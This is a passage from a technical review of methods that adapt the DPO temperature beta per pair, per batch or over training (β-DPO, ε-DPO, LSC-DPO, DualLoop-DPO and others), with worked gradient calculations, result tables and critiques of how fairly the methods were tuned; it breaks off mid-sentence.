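Suppose the margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 and $\alpha$ is 0.6. A pair one standard deviation above the mean gets 2.2 times the baseline beta, and a pair one standard deviation below it gets −0.2 times. Beta is negative for any pair whose margin is more than 1.67 below the mean, and about one pair in five falls in that range. The filter would lower this share to about one in six, and a standard deviation of 5 would raise it to more than one in three.

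Averaging over $n$ random pairs divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$. The table shows how much this changes beta.

| Pairs in the average | Typical change in beta | Share of negative betas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±120% | 20% |
| 4 | ±60% | 5% |
| 16 | ±30% | 0.04% |
| 64 | ±15% | almost none |

The spread of beta is therefore eight times as wide in the per-pair version as it is with batches of 64. Giving single pairs the same 15% spread would require lowering $\alpha$ from 0.6 to 0.075. Wu and colleagues do not report retuning $\alpha$, so their comparison of pairs with batches is equally a comparison of a very strong adjustment with a mild one.

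The negative betas alone could seriously harm training. With a running mean of 2, a pair with a margin of −1 gets a beta of −0.08 and a gradient weight of −0.025, where a fixed beta of 0.1 would give +0.073. Training then pushes the policy further toward the rejected response. Over the whole bell curve, gradient weight in the wrong direction totals slightly more than half the weight in the right direction. The policy can still learn, but less reliably.

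This would also explain why per-pair beta did so badly on the 40% mixture. High-gap pairs spread the margins out, and a wider spread makes more betas negative. However, one of the threshold experiments suggested that the β-DPO code may keep beta positive. If so, low-margin pairs would have had too little influence rather than a harmful one, and the collapse would need another explanation.

The ArmoRM result is harder to interpret because the calculation depends on the scale of the margins, which Wu and colleagues do not report. If the spread of ArmoRM's margins was much less than 2, the per-pair betas would hardly have differed, and something else must have caused the 4.7-point drop.

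### What a batch average responds to

Wu and colleagues say the batch-level version adjusts to the varying quality of data within a batch, but random batches differ little from each other, even when the data is mixed. In the 40% mixture, a batch of 64 averages about 26 high-gap pairs and usually has between 22 and 30, so most of the 15% movement in beta is sampling noise.

A 15% change in beta also has little effect on the gradient once margins are large. Suppose a batch has a mean margin of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. Raising beta by 15% gives more weight to the badly ranked pairs and less to the well-ranked ones, and the two effects nearly cancel. The total gradient weight rises by about 4% without the filter and falls by about 1% with it. These totals are only a rough guide to the size of the update because gradients from different pairs can partly cancel, as Kruzhilov notes.

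The runs in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025), from another group, are consistent with a small effect. β-DPO raised the LC win rate from 46.8% to 48.2% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 22.5% to 23.3% on Mistral-7B-Instruct, and from 67.8% to 68.0% in a third set of runs. Wu and colleagues had reported larger gains on the first two models, of 2.9 and 2.6 points. If the runs used the full method, all of these gains include the filter's effect, so they are an upper estimate of what the batch-level beta contributes.

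### Dependence on the micro-batch size

A GPU often has too little memory for a full batch, so training code splits the batch into micro-batches and adds up their gradients. Lee and colleagues criticise β-DPO for depending strongly on micro-batch size. They do not test this dependence, but it follows from the calculation above if the code averages margins within each micro-batch.

Wu and colleagues used batches of 64 on four GPUs. If each GPU averaged only its own 16 pairs, beta would typically move by 30%, instead of 15% when averaging all 64. With micro-batches of four, it would move by 60% and be negative about 5% of the time. So two people could report the same batch size and $\alpha$ but train with very different betas.

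GPUs that work in parallel can avoid the problem by sharing their averages before computing the loss, which adds little overhead. When one GPU processes several micro-batches in sequence, the full average is available only after the last one, so the code needs either an extra forward pass or the average from the previous step. ε-DPO avoids this difficulty because each pair's beta depends only on that pair and the current baseline, and the method needs a batch average only after the update.

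Small batches also affect the one experiment that includes both β-DPO and ε-DPO under the same conditions. Chai (2026) ran it in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs* to test DualLoop-DPO, a new method that raises beta on uncertain batches and adjusts it to control KL divergence. Chai trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each method at a batch size of 4, so β-DPO averaged over at most four pairs.

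With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, DualLoop-DPO beat β-DPO in 91.3% of comparisons and ε-DPO in 91.0%. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 63.8% and 63.9%. β-DPO and ε-DPO did about equally well against DualLoop-DPO, so these results don't favor setting beta by batch, as β-DPO does, or by pair, as ε-DPO does. But Chai used only about 300 training pairs, 120 steps and one seed, and training may have been too short for either method to move beta far from its starting value.

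### The case for per-pair beta

Lee and colleagues support per-pair control mainly with a comparison on AlpacaEval 2, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct. ε-DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 46.4%, against 43.4% for β-DPO, and a raw win rate of 44.9%, against 38.2%. They copied the β-DPO results from its original paper, but for ε-DPO they searched over four learning rates and three values of $\varepsilon$.

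ε-DPO's result shows that a per-pair method can train stably. It is much weaker evidence that varying beta between pairs is useful, because the betas differ by only about 2% within a batch and the drift of the baseline beta could explain the gain.

The random betas in the SP²DPO experiments are more informative about stability because they varied far more widely than ε-DPO's betas and were unrelated to the pairs. Models trained with them scored lower than with tuned DPO, but higher than before training. Large differences in beta between pairs are therefore not enough to cause a collapse, at least when every beta is positive.

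This makes the linear, unbounded rule the most likely cause of β-DPO's trouble at the pair level. Rerunning the per-pair version with beta limited to, say, 0.05 to 0.2 would be an easy way to check.

### Which data gets the larger beta

The methods differ even more over direction:

| Method | Larger beta for | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| β-DPO | batches with large margins | cautious updates, less overfitting |
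| ε-DPO | pairs with small or negative margins | a stronger signal from confusing pairs |
| Ada-DPO | pairs with small gaps | similar rewards for ambiguous pairs |
| MallowsPO-θ | prompts on which people agree | more weight on clear preferences |
| SP²DPO | large, well-supported differences | more influence for important pairs |
| DualLoop-DPO | batches where the model is uncertain | stronger gradients on ambiguous prompts |

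Some of this disagreement arises because the papers describe a larger beta in opposite ways. Rho, like Wu and colleagues, calls it more conservative, while *SP^2DPO* and Chai associate it with stronger updates. Which description fits a pair depends on whether its margin is above or below the turning point of 1.28.

Lee and colleagues overlook the turning point when they argue that β-DPO would raise beta on the Bessie Smith pair and so increase the gradient from a noisy label. At that pair's margin of 88, the gradient weight is below $10^{-38}$, and raising beta makes it even smaller. The policy has already learned the doubtful preference, so changing beta on that pair can no longer help or harm.

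### Large margins or small ones

Lee and colleagues say that ε-DPO adjusts beta in the opposite direction to β-DPO. The next table checks this for three pairs in a run with a baseline beta of 0.1 and a running mean margin of 2. Each adjustment is set to 10% of beta, in the direction given by the method. The table uses the per-pair form of β-DPO and ignores ε-DPO's correction for length.

| Margin | β-DPO's choice | Gradient weight | ε-DPO's choice | Gradient weight |
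|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | lower | −12% | raise | +12% |
| 0.5 | lower | −7% | lower | −7% |
| 3 | raise | −18% | lower | +19% |

The two methods move beta in opposite directions for the pairs at −2 and 3. Both lower it for the pair at 0.5, because ε-DPO lowers beta when the gap is above zero and β-DPO lowers it when the margin is below the running mean.

For small changes in beta, adjusting in β-DPO's direction strengthens the signal from a pair only if its margin lies between the running mean and 1.28. It weakens the signal from every other pair, including the large-margin pairs that receive a higher beta. Much like β-DPO's filter, the adjustment therefore reduces the influence of pairs at both ends of the distribution. ε-DPO strengthens the signal from pairs with negative margins and pairs above 1.28, and weakens it for those in between. This increases the signal from confusing examples,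 as intended, but also from easy ones. At ε-DPO's usual setting, the changes are about a tenth as large as those in the table.

The important question is whether pairs that the policy ranks incorrectly should count for more or less. Gao and colleagues found that leaving out the most difficult pairs improved win rates, which favours counting them for less. But they used a fixed beta and removed the pairs completely, so moderate changes in weight could have a different effect. A fair test would use the same bounded rule to increase the weight of incorrectly ranked pairs in one run and decrease it in another.

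DualLoop-DPO and β-DPO conflict less than they appear to. DualLoop-DPO raises beta on uncertain batches, which strengthens their gradients, while β-DPO raises it on well-separated batches, which mostly weakens theirs, so both changes shift learning toward uncertain data. The methods disagree only when β-DPO lowers beta on a low-margin batch, because this weakens gradients that DualLoop-DPO would strengthen.

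When Chai removed the part of DualLoop-DPO that reacts to uncertainty, the win rate fell from 86% to 80%. This suggests that raising beta on uncertain batches helps, but with at most 200 prompts in each comparison, the difference could be due to chance.

### Ambiguous preferences

ε-DPO and Ada-DPO both appear to give ambiguous pairs a larger beta, but the effects on the gradient differ, because Ada-DPO has no beta in front of the gradient weight. At a gap of 3, doubling the effective beta from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the weight in ordinary DPO from 0.043 to 0.071. In Ada-DPO, the same change lowers it from 0.43 to 0.35.

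MallowsPO gives ambiguous prompts a smaller beta. Early in training, this also weakens their gradients, so MallowsPO and Ada-DPO have a similar effect on pairs with a small positive gap even though they move beta in opposite directions. Hong and colleagues point out that Ada-DPO's scaling is the opposite of ordinary temperature scaling, which makes predictions less confident on uncertain data, whereas MallowsPO scales in the ordinary direction.

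The two methods differ more in the gaps they train the model toward. With enough labels on similar pairs, the best gap is $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$ divided by the effective beta, where $p$ is the share of people who prefer the chosen response. The table compares the best gaps for two prompts. For MallowsPO, the reward difference is 1 on both prompts and only the agreement differs. For Ada-DPO, $\rho$ is −0.5 and $\tau$ lies between 5 and 50, as in the earlier example.

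| Agreement | DPO, beta 0.1 | MallowsPO-θ | Ada-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 22 | 10 | 110 |

MallowsPO removes the difference between the two prompts' gaps, while Ada-DPO makes it much larger. Which is better depends on why people disagree. If one response is better and the annotators are careless, MallowsPO's equal gaps make sense. If people have different tastes, there is little reason to push the policy strongly toward the majority's choice, and Ada-DPO's narrow gap is safer. MallowsPO's own motivating example, the best American city to live in, is a matter of taste, so it fits the narrow gap better. In practice, MallowsPO's small gradients on ambiguous prompts may stop the policy from reaching the wider gap.

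A newer method also adapts to uncertainty about the prompt, but learns the scale instead of computing it from entropy. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) combines this scale with an offset for the strength of each preference. One version also divides each response's implicit reward by its length. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this version had an LC win rate of 21.62% on AlpacaEval, compared with 16.39% for DPO. It also won 68.00% and 65.31% of comparisons with a matched DPO model on two evaluation sets, with a reward model as the judge. Because this version changes three things at once, these results do not show how much the prompt scale contributes.

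MallowsPO and DualLoop-DPO may disagree most directly, because both use entropy to set beta. MallowsPO lowers beta when entropy is high, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that people disagree. DualLoop-DPO raises beta when entropy is high, and Chai assumes that the entropy reflects what the model has yet to learn rather than noise in the labels. Chai refers only to "batch entropy", but if this also means the entropy of next-token predictions, the two methods adjust beta in opposite directions based on nearly the same measurement.

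Chai checked the assumption by having 90 prompts judged again three times. About 7% of the verdicts changed at every level of entropy. This suggests that labels are no less reliable for high-entropy prompts, which supports giving those prompts a larger beta and casts some doubt on entropy as a measure of disagreement. But the sample is small, and repeated judging measures consistency, not whether different people would agree.

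## Beta that changes over the course of training

Beta can also change over the course of training. A schedule sets beta for every step before the run begins, so it requires no estimate of data quality but cannot react to what happens during training. Feedback control adjusts beta in response to measurements taken during training, such as the average margin or the KL divergence. The drifting baseline beta in Lee and colleagues' method is one example of feedback control, but two methods from 2026, LSC-DPO and DualLoop-DPO, use feedback more directly.

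### Linear, cosine and exponential schedules

Let $f$ be the fraction of the run completed, from 0 to 1. The three usual schedules from a starting value $\beta_0$ to a final value $\beta_{\text{end}}$ are

$$\beta_{\text{lin}} = \beta_0 + f\,(\beta_{\text{end}} - \beta_0)$$

$$\beta_{\text{cos}} = \beta_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \cos(\pi f)\big)(\beta_{\text{end}} - \beta_0)$$

$$\beta_{\text{exp}} = \beta_0\,(\beta_{\text{end}}/\beta_0)^{f}$$

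The table shows beta decreasing from 0.1 to 0.01. The last column gives the learning rate as a fraction of its peak, assuming the cosine decay that most DPO experiments use.

| Share of run | Linear | Cosine | Exponential | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 100% |
| 25% | 0.078 | 0.087 | 0.056 | 85% |
| 50% | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.032 | 50% |
| 75% | 0.033 | 0.023 | 0.018 | 15% |
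| 100% | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0% |

The linear and cosine schedules have the same midpoint, but the cosine schedule changes beta slowly at the start and end of the run. The exponential schedule lowers beta by the same percentage at every step, so it spends more of the run at low values.

### Reasons for falling and for rising beta

The main argument for lowering beta during training is that ordinary DPO gradually stops learning from pairs it already ranks correctly. At a gap of 50, lowering beta from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the gradient weight from 0.00067 to 0.0038, so the policy can keep widening the gaps for these pairs. At a gap of zero, the same change cuts the weight from 0.05 to 0.005. A falling beta therefore shifts late training from pairs the policy has not yet learned toward pairs it has.

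A rising beta starts with weak gradients and lets the policy move far from the reference, then reduces the gap at which learning stops. This makes sense if the danger is overfitting late in the run.

TR-DPO, from *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024), updates the reference policy during training. Like lowering beta, this restores the gradient for well-ranked pairs, but it does so by narrowing the measured gap between the policy and its reference. Lowering beta keeps the original model as the reference.

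*The Viscosity of Logic* tests a falling beta directly in a small experiment with two sets of Mistral-7B runs, each with five seeds. One set trained for 200 steps at a beta of 0.01. The other trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 more at 0.01. The second set did worse on formatting tasks and on three logic questions, where its average margin for the correct answer was −0.12, compared with +0.29 for the first set. The paper concludes that starting with a high beta and lowering it is not a safe strategy for DPO.

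The experiment does not support such a broad conclusion, because the runs with falling beta also had twice as many steps. Training for 400 steps at a beta of 0.01 might have caused the same loss. The statistical evidence is also borderline. For logic, a t-test gives a p-value of 0.032 and a rank test gives 0.0625, the lowest value possible for that test with five pairs of runs.

A schedule that lowers beta during training can lower it too far. In *GAW-PO* (2026), a paper on token weighting, ordinary DPO did best at a fixed beta of about 0.02 and much worse at lower values. Those runs used a learning rate of 0.00001, about twenty times that of many UltraFeedback experiments, so the threshold may be lower in other setups. A schedule that reaches a low beta only at the end, when the learning rate is close to zero, should also do less damage than a whole run at that value.

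### Interaction with the learning-rate schedule

The beginning of a beta schedule affects training much more than the end because the learning rate decays. Meng and colleagues, whose training set-up many later papers copy, raise the learning rate over the first 10% of steps and then lower it along a cosine. If we ignore the warm-up, the first half of such a run accounts for 82% of the learning rate summed over all steps, and the last quarter accounts for only 2.5%.

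A schedule that lowers beta linearly from 0.1 to 0.01 has a plain average of 0.055, but weighting each beta by the learning rate at that step gives 0.073. The same schedule in reverse has a weighted average of 0.037. Comparing falling and rising schedules therefore also compares a higher average beta with a lower one. A fairer experiment would include a fixed-beta run at each weighted average.

Kruzhilov points out that beta's effect on step size also complicates learning-rate scheduling. Under plain gradient descent, the update from a pair with a gap of zero is proportional to the learning rate times beta. Halfway through the linear schedule, the learning rate is at 50% of its starting value and beta is at 55%, so this update is 28% of its original size. If beta instead rises from 0.01 to 0.1, the update is 2.75 times as large at the halfway point as at the start, so the rising beta acts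 like a much longer warm-up.

Adam compensates for this effect less well than it does for a fixed beta. With common settings, its estimate of the typical gradient size averages over roughly the last thousand steps, but an epoch on UltraFeedback has only about 470, so the estimate still includes the large gradients from the start of the run. If nothing else about the gradients changed, the last steps of the falling schedule would be about a sixth as large as with a constant beta, before accounting for the learning rate. With Kruzhilov's centered loss, a schedule would change only how quickly learning from a pair levels off.

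### How LSC-DPO controls beta

Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, published in October, use feedback to keep DPO from levelling off too early. LSC stands for "learning-signal-controlled". At step $k$, the method takes the average log-ratio gap of the batch, $\bar h_k$, and multiplies it by the current beta:

$$z_k = \beta_k \bar h_k$$

The learning signal is $\sigma(-z_k)$. It starts at 0.5 and falls as the policy separates the pairs. Qu and colleagues choose a target margin $z^*$, usually 0.4, which corresponds to a signal of 0.401, and update beta with

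$$\beta_{k+1} = \beta_k \exp\big[-\eta\,(z_k - z^*)\big].$$

The control rate $\eta$ sets how quickly beta reacts. Beta falls when the average margin is above the target and rises when it is below. Because the rule multiplies beta by an exponential, beta can never turn negative, whereas it can in the β-DPO formula.

For example, suppose beta is 0.01 and the average gap is 60. The margin is then 0.6 and the signal is 0.354. With a control rate of 0.1, the next beta is $0.01\,e^{-0.02} \approx 0.0098$. If the gap stayed at 60, beta would settle at $0.4/60 \approx 0.0067$. In practice the gap keeps growing, so beta keeps falling, roughly in inverse proportion to the gap.

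Near the target, each update multiplies the remaining error in $\log\beta$ by $1 - \eta z^*$, so the error shrinks as long as $\eta z^*$ is between 0 and 2. With the default values the factor is 0.96, and the error halves about every 17 updates. In experiments on Anthropic HH with a target of 0.4, the signal fluctuated much more at a control rate of $\eta = 5$, where $\eta z^* = 2$, and no longer followed the target reliably at $\eta = 8$.

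Beta keeps its initial value until the signal first drops to a threshold, when control starts. Qu and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.40, 0.43 and 0.45 on UltraFeedback. In the Llama run they analyse in detail, control started at step 84.

How often beta changes also matters for reproducing the method. The pseudocode shows one update per batch, but the description of the matching schedules specifies one update per gathered micro-batch, meaning the pairs that all the GPUs process at the same time. The batch size was 128 on four GPUs. If each GPU processed four pairs at a time, a gathered micro-batch would have 16 pairs and beta would change eight times per optimiser step. An implementation that updated beta once per step would then react eight times more slowly at the same control rate.

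### What the learning signal leaves out

The gradient weight is $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$, where $\sigma(-\beta h)$ is the learning signal. Lowering $\beta$ raises the signal but also shrinks the factor that multiplies it, and at the margins in these runs the net effect is a smaller gradient weight.

On Llama, the signal in the fixed-beta run ended at 0.343, which corresponds to a margin of 0.65 and an average gap of 65. A pair with that gap has a gradient weight of $0.01 \times 0.343 = 0.0034$. To reach the target at the same gap, LSC-DPO needs a beta of 0.0062, which gives a weight of $0.0062 \times 0.401 = 0.0025$. The pair's gradient is therefore about a quarter smaller, even though its learning signal is higher. The measured gradients were also smaller, with an average norm after control began of 73.4 for LSC-DPO and 90.3 for DPO. Qu and colleagues correctly take this as evidence that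 the method doesn't work by amplifying gradients, but it also makes "stronger learning signal" a misleading description.

LSC-DPO more likely works by changing the balance between pairs. With beta at 0.01, a pair with a gap of −50 has about five times the gradient weight of a pair with a gap of 200. At 0.0062, it has only 2.6 times the weight, so well-separated pairs keep more of their influence. This may be the only effect that matters if Qu and colleagues also used gradient clipping, which scales down any gradient above a maximum norm. Their training library clips at a norm of 1 by default, and their gradients averaged 30 even before control began. If they kept the default, clipping would cancel most of beta's effect on overall step size.

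Ada-DPO adjusts each pair's temperature to hold that pair's prediction at a preset level. LSC-DPO does something similar at the batch level. It holds the average margin at a level equivalent to a preference probability of 60%, so training never reaches the point where most pairs have almost no gradient.

### LSC-DPO against fixed beta and schedules

Qu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on example conversations, then trained it on UltraFeedback for one epoch. All runs in the table start with a beta of 0.01, and the three schedules end at the same beta as LSC-DPO. The scores are from AlpacaEval 2.

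| Method | LC win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 6.8% | 3.7% |
| DPO, fixed beta | 19.2% | 17.7% |
| β-DPO | 16.6% | 16.5% |
| ε-DPO | 19.6% | 17.6% |
| Linear schedule | 19.7% | 18.4% |
| Cosine schedule | 19.1% | 18.1% |
| Exponential schedule | 20.3% | 18.5% |
| LSC-DPO | 22.7% | 21.1% |

LSC-DPO leads DPO by 3.5 points, and each score has a standard error of 1.0 to 1.2 points from the choice of test questions alone. On Qwen3-8B, the length-controlled win rate rose from 17.2% to 22.1%. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations from 1 to 10, LSC-DPO scored 6.9 on Llama, tying the best other methods, and 7.8 on Qwen, where DPO scored 7.6.

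The schedules show that the gain does not come merely from starting at 0.01 and finishing at LSC-DPO's final value. They are weaker evidence that feedback is necessary. If LSC-DPO ended near 0.0062, as the calculation above suggests, the betas in the three schedules would never have differed by more than about 6%, and all would have stayed fairly close to the fixed beta of 0.01. We would then expect similar scores, and the spread from 19.1% to 20.3% is probably noise.

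Beta in LSC-DPO may also have followed a path that none of the schedules could match. If feedback control starts at a signal of 0.45, the average margin is only 0.2, half its target, so beta rises above 0.01 before it falls. A better comparison would record beta throughout an LSC-DPO run and replay those values in a run with a different seed. If the replay scored as well, a good schedule could provide the benefit without any feedback. If it scored worse, reacting to each batch would matter.

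The fixed-beta baseline also may not be well tuned. Qu and colleagues tried fixed betas of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, and kept the learning rate at 0.0000005 for every method. DPO did best at 0.01, the lowest beta, so its optimum may be lower still, in the range where LSC-DPO seems to finish. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) searched fixed betas down to 0.001 on the same dataset, with four learning rates for each. DPO runs with fixed betas of 0.005 and 0.003 would be the most useful addition to the LSC-DPO experiments.

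LSC-DPO had more settings to choose from. Before the main evaluation, Qu and colleagues used a separate part of Anthropic HH to narrow the target to between 0.35 and 0.45. But the headline results use a target of 0.40 for Llama and 0.35 for Qwen, which are the best of the eight targets for each model on AlpacaEval 2.

| Target margin | Llama LC | Qwen LC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4.3% | 18.6% |
| 0.30 | 14.7% | 21.1% |
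| 0.35 | 20.9% | 22.1% |
| 0.40 | 22.7% | 18.9% |
| 0.45 | 21.1% | 18.6% |
| 0.70 | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| DPO | 19.2% | 17.2% |

With a single target of 0.40 for both models, the gains over DPO are 3.5 and 1.7 points. With 0.35, they are 1.7 and 4.9. LSC-DPO therefore still beats DPO with a shared target, but by less than in the headline results. On Llama, a target of 0.20 gave a lower score than no preference training. Kruzhilov found training less stable as the loss approached its linear limit at zero beta, and a very low target moves LSC-DPO toward that limit. A target of 0.70 on Llama is close to the margin of 0.65 that DPO reaches without a target, and it gives nearly the same result as DPO.

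It is also uncertain how well the gains carry over to other benchmarks. Qu and colleagues left out Arena-Hard because OpenAI had retired the judge model used in earlier studies. When they used GPT-4.1 as the judge instead, the DPO and SimPO models released by Meng and colleagues scored 16.3% and 20.1%, both below the 26.4% scored by the model before preference training.

### Starting from the wrong beta

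The best evidence for feedback comes from an experiment in which Qu and colleagues repeated the Llama runs with five initial betas, keeping LSC-DPO's target at 0.4. The table gives LC win rates, and its last column uses a correction to the target.

| Initial beta | DPO | β-DPO | ε-DPO | LSC-DPO | LSC-DPO, corrected target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19.2% | 16.6% | 19.6% | 22.7% | – |
| 0.05 | 10.4% | 10.5% | 15.6% | 19.6% | 21.5% |
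| 0.1 | 8.7% | 10.8% | 12.9% | 19.1% | 21.1% |
| 0.3 | 8.3% | 7.3% | 8.8% | 15.3% | 20.4% |
| 0.8 | 6.6% | 6.9% | 6.9% | 15.2% | 19.7% |

At an initial beta of 0.1, a common default, LSC-DPO scored more than twice as high as DPO, a gap far too large to be noise. The controller can therefore find a suitable range for beta even when the user starts it ten times too high. But this result does not show whether a changing beta beats a good fixed one. A schedule that lowers beta from 0.1 to 0.005 might also recover much of the lost performance, but the schedule experiments only started from 0.01.

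LSC-DPO still lost 7.5 points between the best and worst initial values. The cosine learning rate probably contributes to this, because the run makes its largest updates while beta is still too high. Qu and colleagues explain the loss in terms of the learning signal, which drops faster early in training when beta is large. They add up the shortfall over the first $H$ steps relative to an anchor run, here the one that started at 0.01:

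$$D = \sum_{t=1}^{H}\Big[\sigma\big(-z_t^{\text{anchor}}\big) - \sigma(-z_t)\Big]$$

They then spread the shortfall $D$ over the remaining $T - H$ steps by raising the target signal by $D/(T-H)$. If the shortfall is 6 and 400 steps remain, the target signal rises by 0.015, from 0.401 to 0.416, and the target margin falls from 0.40 to about 0.34.

The correction helped at all four other initial values, by up to 5.1 points, and applying half of it gave scores in between. These results fit the proposed explanation, but Qu and colleagues didn't try a correction larger than the formula's, so the experiment doesn't show that the formula gives the best target. A lower target also lowers beta for the rest of the run, which may explain the improvement without a signal budget.

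The correction is not very practical either. It requires an anchor run from a good initial beta, and the model from that run scored 22.7%, higher than any of the corrected runs, so anyone who has that model could keep it instead.

### The two loops of DualLoop-DPO

Chai published DualLoop-DPO in March 2026 as a three-page paper in the proceedings of AAAI, a general AI conference. Its fast loop computes the beta for each batch from a base value and the batch entropy $\tilde H$:

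$$\beta_{\text{total}} = \beta_{\text{base}}\,(1 + 4\tilde H)$$

The slow loop adjusts the base value using a moving average of the KL divergence, with a target of 0.04:

$$\beta_{\text{base}} \leftarrow \beta_{\text{base}}\exp\left(0.01\cdot\frac{\text{KL}_{\text{avg}} - 0.04}{0.04}\right)$$

The base beta starts at 0.1 and must stay between 0.05 and 2.0. It does not change while the running average of KL is within 10% of the target. Each new KL measurement has a weight of 0.1 in that average.

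With an entropy of 0.5, for example, the fast loop immediately triples beta from 0.1 to 0.3. The slow loop takes much longer to have an effect. It raises the base by 1% per step if the KL divergence is twice the target, and lowers it by 1% per step if the divergence is near zero, as at the start of training. At that rate, the base needs 69 steps to reach its lower limit. The experiments had only 120 steps, so most of the variation in beta probably came from the fast loop.

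The loops also rely on opposite assumptions about what beta does. Chai motivates the fast loop by arguing that a larger beta amplifies updates and that a beta set too high causes drift from the reference. The slow loop raises beta when drift is already too large, which by Chai's argument would increase the drift further. The slow loop works as intended only if a larger beta holds the policy back. A larger beta does reduce the gap at which learning levels off, but it does not reduce the first gradients. In a run this short, many pairs may never get past that early stage.

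Chai trained only a small set of weights added to a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 0.5% of UltraFeedback. For the fixed-beta baseline, Chai tried 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 on 50 prompts and chose the highest, 0.2. Since the fast loop can easily push beta above 0.2, DualLoop-DPO's advantage might come from a larger average beta. Chai also compared DualLoop-DPO with an annealed beta but does not give the schedule's shape or endpoints, so the result is hard to use as evidence about schedules.

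On 200 new prompts, DualLoop-DPO won 86.3% of comparisons with the fixed-beta model, 86.0% with the annealed-beta model and 87.0% with the untrained model, averaged over two judge models. These results are hard to reconcile with the baseline search, where the fixed-beta model beat the untrained one 88% of the time. If win rates followed the Bradley-Terry model, a method that beat the fixed-beta model 86% of the time should beat the untrained model about 98% of the time. The small size of the baseline search can't explain the 11-point difference. The judges may have been responding to some feature of style for which win rates don't combine as Bradley-Terry predicts. In any case, the 86% win rate is a poor guide to how much better the answers were.

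Removing the moving average lowered the win rate from 86% to 78%, the largest drop in the ablations. This is surprising if the slow loop then used the raw KL, because a loop that changes beta by about 1% per step already smooths out most of the noise. With one seed and at most 200 prompts per comparison, the drop may have nothing to do with the moving average.

The trained model did about as well on HelpSteer2, another set of general requests, winning 86% of the time against the fixed-beta model. On safety prompts from Anthropic HH, it beat the fixed-beta model 83.3% of the time but the untrained model only 30.5% of the time. The judges rated all the DPO variants less safe than the untrained model, though controlling beta made the decline smaller.

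## Whether the gains survive matched tuning

An adaptive method usually has more settings than DPO, and the people who propose it have more reason to tune it well. Its reported gain may come from that extra tuning, a better average beta or some other part of the method, rather than from adapting beta. None of the adaptive-beta papers discussed so far rules out all of these explanations. The experiments on MallowsPO and AdaDPO come closest to tuning the adaptive method and DPO equally, and their gains were fairly small.

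### What a matched comparison requires

A fair comparison between adaptive and fixed beta uses the same starting model, training pairs and judge for both. The fixed-beta baseline also needs a joint search over beta and the learning rate, because the best value of one depends on the other. In the MallowsPO experiments, DPO did best with a beta of 0.05 at the higher learning rate, but the best score in the whole grid came from a beta of 0.01 at the lower learning rate. Choosing beta at the higher learning rate and then tuning the learning rate at that beta would have given a score 2 points below the best in the grid.

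*Pre-DPO* describes a smaller search than a full grid. It tries seven betas at one learning rate, keeps the two best, and tries four other learning rates for each, which takes 15 runs for DPO instead of 35. Keeping two betas lowers the risk of discarding the best one early, but it would not have helped in the MallowsPO example, where 0.01 came last at the higher learning rate. The Pre-DPO method, which trains with a better reference model, also generally needed a larger beta than DPO, so a matched comparison requires a separate search for each method rather than a shared beta.

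Equal tuning effort means roughly the same number of runs for each method, not the same number of values for each setting. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) shows the difference, although its methods keep beta fixed. It lists three betas for DPO. For N-DPO, the proposed alternative, it lists three betas and five values of an additional setting, which makes 15 combinations if the search tried them all. The paper's comparison with SimPO is much fairer, with 15 combinations for SimPO and 16 for the proposed variant.

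After the search, each method should be retrained with several new seeds and scored on questions not used to choose its settings. Otherwise the reported score partly reflects the luck that made a setting look best.

The comparison should also hold KL divergence equal. Lee and colleagues compared win rates at equal divergence for ε-DPO on Anthropic HH, but not on the benchmarks they used for their main results.

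Divergence figures from different papers may not be comparable. When Lee and colleagues studied how the size of ε affects training, they averaged the divergence over the reference model's distribution, whereas the RLHF penalty averages it over the policy's. Meng and colleagues measured it on the chosen responses in a held-out set. A comparison needs to estimate divergence the same way for every method.

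### Controls that isolate adaptivity

A matched search can show that a whole method beats a fixed beta, but testing whether adaptation is responsible requires runs that remove only the adaptation.

| Control run | What it tests | Closest published experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with a fixed beta | whether discarding pairs is enough | Wu and colleagues, on Anthropic HH |
| Fixed beta at the adaptive run's average | whether the average value is enough | none of the papers discussed here |
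| Recorded beta path replayed as a schedule | whether beta has to react to the current data | Qu and colleagues' schedules, which match only the start and end |
| Per-pair betas shuffled among the pairs | whether it matters which pair gets which beta | He and colleagues' random betas, which have a different distribution |

Wu and colleagues kept beta at 0.1 in the filter-only run, but filtering may change which fixed beta is best. *ξ-DPO* (2026) gives a reason to expect this in its analysis of SimPO, where beta's overall effect on the gradients depends on the mix of wrongly ranked and well-separated pairs. A filter changes that mix, so the filter-only run needs its own search over beta.

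The average-beta control is hard to set because different averages match different properties of the adaptive run. Suppose an adaptive method gives half the pairs a beta of 0.05 and the other half 0.2. The arithmetic mean, 0.125, matches the average gradient weight at the start of training. But the two halves reach a preference probability of 90% at gaps of 44 and 11, which average 27.5, and a fixed beta would have to be 0.08 to require that average gap. Running both 0.08 and 0.125 would be best. When beta also changes over time, the average should weight each step by its learning rate.

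Shuffling the betas keeps their whole distribution, so there is no need to choose an average. In a method like ε-DPO, whose baseline drifts during training, the shuffle should stay within each batch to preserve the drift.

A replayed schedule should use a different random seed, so that each beta is applied to a batch that had no influence on it. With the same seed and batch order, the replay would reproduce the original run almost exactly, including its adjustments to individual batches.

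### How much of a gain could be noise

If a model wins 40% of the 805 comparisons in AlpacaEval 2, the standard error of its win rate is

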